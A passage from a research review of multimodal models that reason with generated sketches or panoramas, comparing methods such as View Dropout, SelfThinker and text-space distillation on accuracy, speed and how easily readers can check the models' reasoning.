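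A correct target doesn't guarantee a useful picture, however. The View Dropout study gave panoramas to another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, along with the original photographs. Correct panoramas raised its accuracy by 10.8 points, but panoramas drawn by the trained Bagel didn't change its average accuracy. Bagel's panoramas helped with direction, distance and counting, but hurt on questions about which object appears in both photographs. A model trained to rely on its panorama may therefore rely on one with serious mistakes. The researchers say View Dropout doesn't improve the quality of the drawing.

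These methods also do not detect when a model draws a correct picture for the wrong reason, such as a colleague's remark. Detecting this would require a test with planted hints, which none of these studies ran. Training on a measure also makes it weaker evidence, as with lens tuning. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by using different judges for training and testing, but both judges assess nearly the same thing.

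### Learning from pictures, then answering without them

*SelfThinker* takes the opposite course and uses pictures only as teaching material. It starts from ThinkMorph, which generates six helper pictures for each training problem. To decide whether a picture $v$ helps with an image $I$ and question $q$, a frozen copy of the model calculates how much it raises the probability of the correct answer $d$:

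$$u(v) = \log p(d \mid I, q, v) - \log p(d \mid I, q)$$

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, $u$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Adding any second picture can shift this score, so the method also scores pictures drawn for other problems. It keeps the best of the six pictures only if that picture scores higher than nearly all of the mismatched ones. For visual search, 1,092 of 1,500 problems passed this test.

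Two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, then work on each of these problems. The student receives only the original image and writes its reasoning in text. The teacher also receives the verified picture. Training moves the student's probability for each next word towards the teacher's, and the finished model reasons in text without drawing.

The student averaged 64.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for ThinkMorph without drawing. Most of that gain didn't require a helpful picture. The student still reached 61.8% when the teacher was given random noise instead, and 60.7% when there was no second picture. The 64.0% is the best of 13 training runs, which averaged 62.4%. Part of the improvement comes from finishing more answers. With drawing switched off, ThinkMorph often stopped at the marker that opens an image, and it completed only 32% to 73% of its answers across five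 benchmarks.

The student scored 99.0% with a picture and 98.9% without one on the 1,092 visual search problems used in training. With accuracy so close to 100%, a picture could hardly have added anything. A version trained only on navigation puzzles, and not on these problems, provides better evidence. It scored 92.9% both with the picture and without it. So the student no longer needs the picture on this task, which only requires finding a shape or a colour.

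Sketches may be hardest to replace on mazes, the task where they mattered most. SelfThinker solved only 15.8% of the mazes in VSP, whereas ThinkMorph solved 72.2% with its own drawings in Lu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and ThinkMorph's reported scores on VSP without pictures range from 1.2% to 73.3%.

In *Visual-OPSD*, Li and colleagues trained a text-only student from a teacher that used pictures. The student gained 3.40 points and ran 14.3 times as fast. They conclude that pictures can help in training even when they are of little use at test time.

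### Moving the content into words

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, also train a text-only student, but their worked solutions come with written steps. The teacher learns from solutions in which each step may have a picture. The student gets the same text and the original image without those pictures. It learns to reproduce the written steps and to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word:

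$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\text{teacher} \parallel \text{student})$$

The last term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If a picture is a crop of the original image, another term trains the student to attend to the same region as the teacher.

On four kinds of puzzle, the student scored 75.5% and the teacher 61.2%. This doesn't show that text beats drawing, because the teacher had learned to reason with pictures and received none in the test. The results on a broader set of benchmarks help to show where the improvement came from:

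| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 57.8 |
| Trained on the written steps only | 56.2 |
| Teacher, tested without pictures | 54.9 |
| Student, without attention training | 57.1 |
| Student, with attention training | 61.8 |

Training the student to match the teacher's words added less than a point over training on text alone. Training it to attend to the right region of the image added another 4.7 points, and without that training the student was no better than the original model. Much of what this student learned from the pictures was therefore where to attend, which doesn't appear in the words it writes.

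The student's text can also be misleading. In one example, the student correctly identifies a baseball bat that the teacher mistook for a walking stick, but refers to a "zoomed-in view" that does not exist. A reader would reasonably conclude that the model had enlarged the image and checked. Yang and colleagues explain that the student inherited the phrase from the teacher's format. Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether CapImagine's answers depend on its written steps by corrupting its descriptions, but Yang and colleagues did not test this for the student.

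### What readers gain and lose

For some problems, a reader may lose little when a model reasons in text without a sketch. A person can check a sentence such as "the object in his left hand is a baseball bat" against the photograph. A program can check a written list of moves through a maze, just as it can check the coordinates of a drawn stroke.

Layouts are harder to put into words. In the View Dropout study, Bagel scored 50.4% on similar rooms when trained to explain its reasoning in text, compared with 80.6% when trained to answer directly and 85.2% with panoramas. The researchers blame inconsistent explanations in the training data, since the same room can be described in many ways but has only one correct panorama from a given position. Text would also be harder for a reader to check, because a missing desk is easier to overlook in a description of the furniture than in a panorama.

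The main practical reason to drop the sketches is speed. Generating one of SelfThinker's training examples with a sketch took 59 to 75 seconds on one processor. But Gu and colleagues found that reusing calculations between denoising steps cut their model's time per V\* Bench question from about 62 seconds to 21, without lowering accuracy. That was less than the 44 seconds Bagel took to reason in text, so developers may not have to remove the sketches to get a fast model.

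*Oddin* replaces the intermediate pictures with latent tokens and runs its image generator only for the final picture. A reader would have no pictures or words showing the intermediate steps, and would need a decoder or a lens to interpret the latent tokens.
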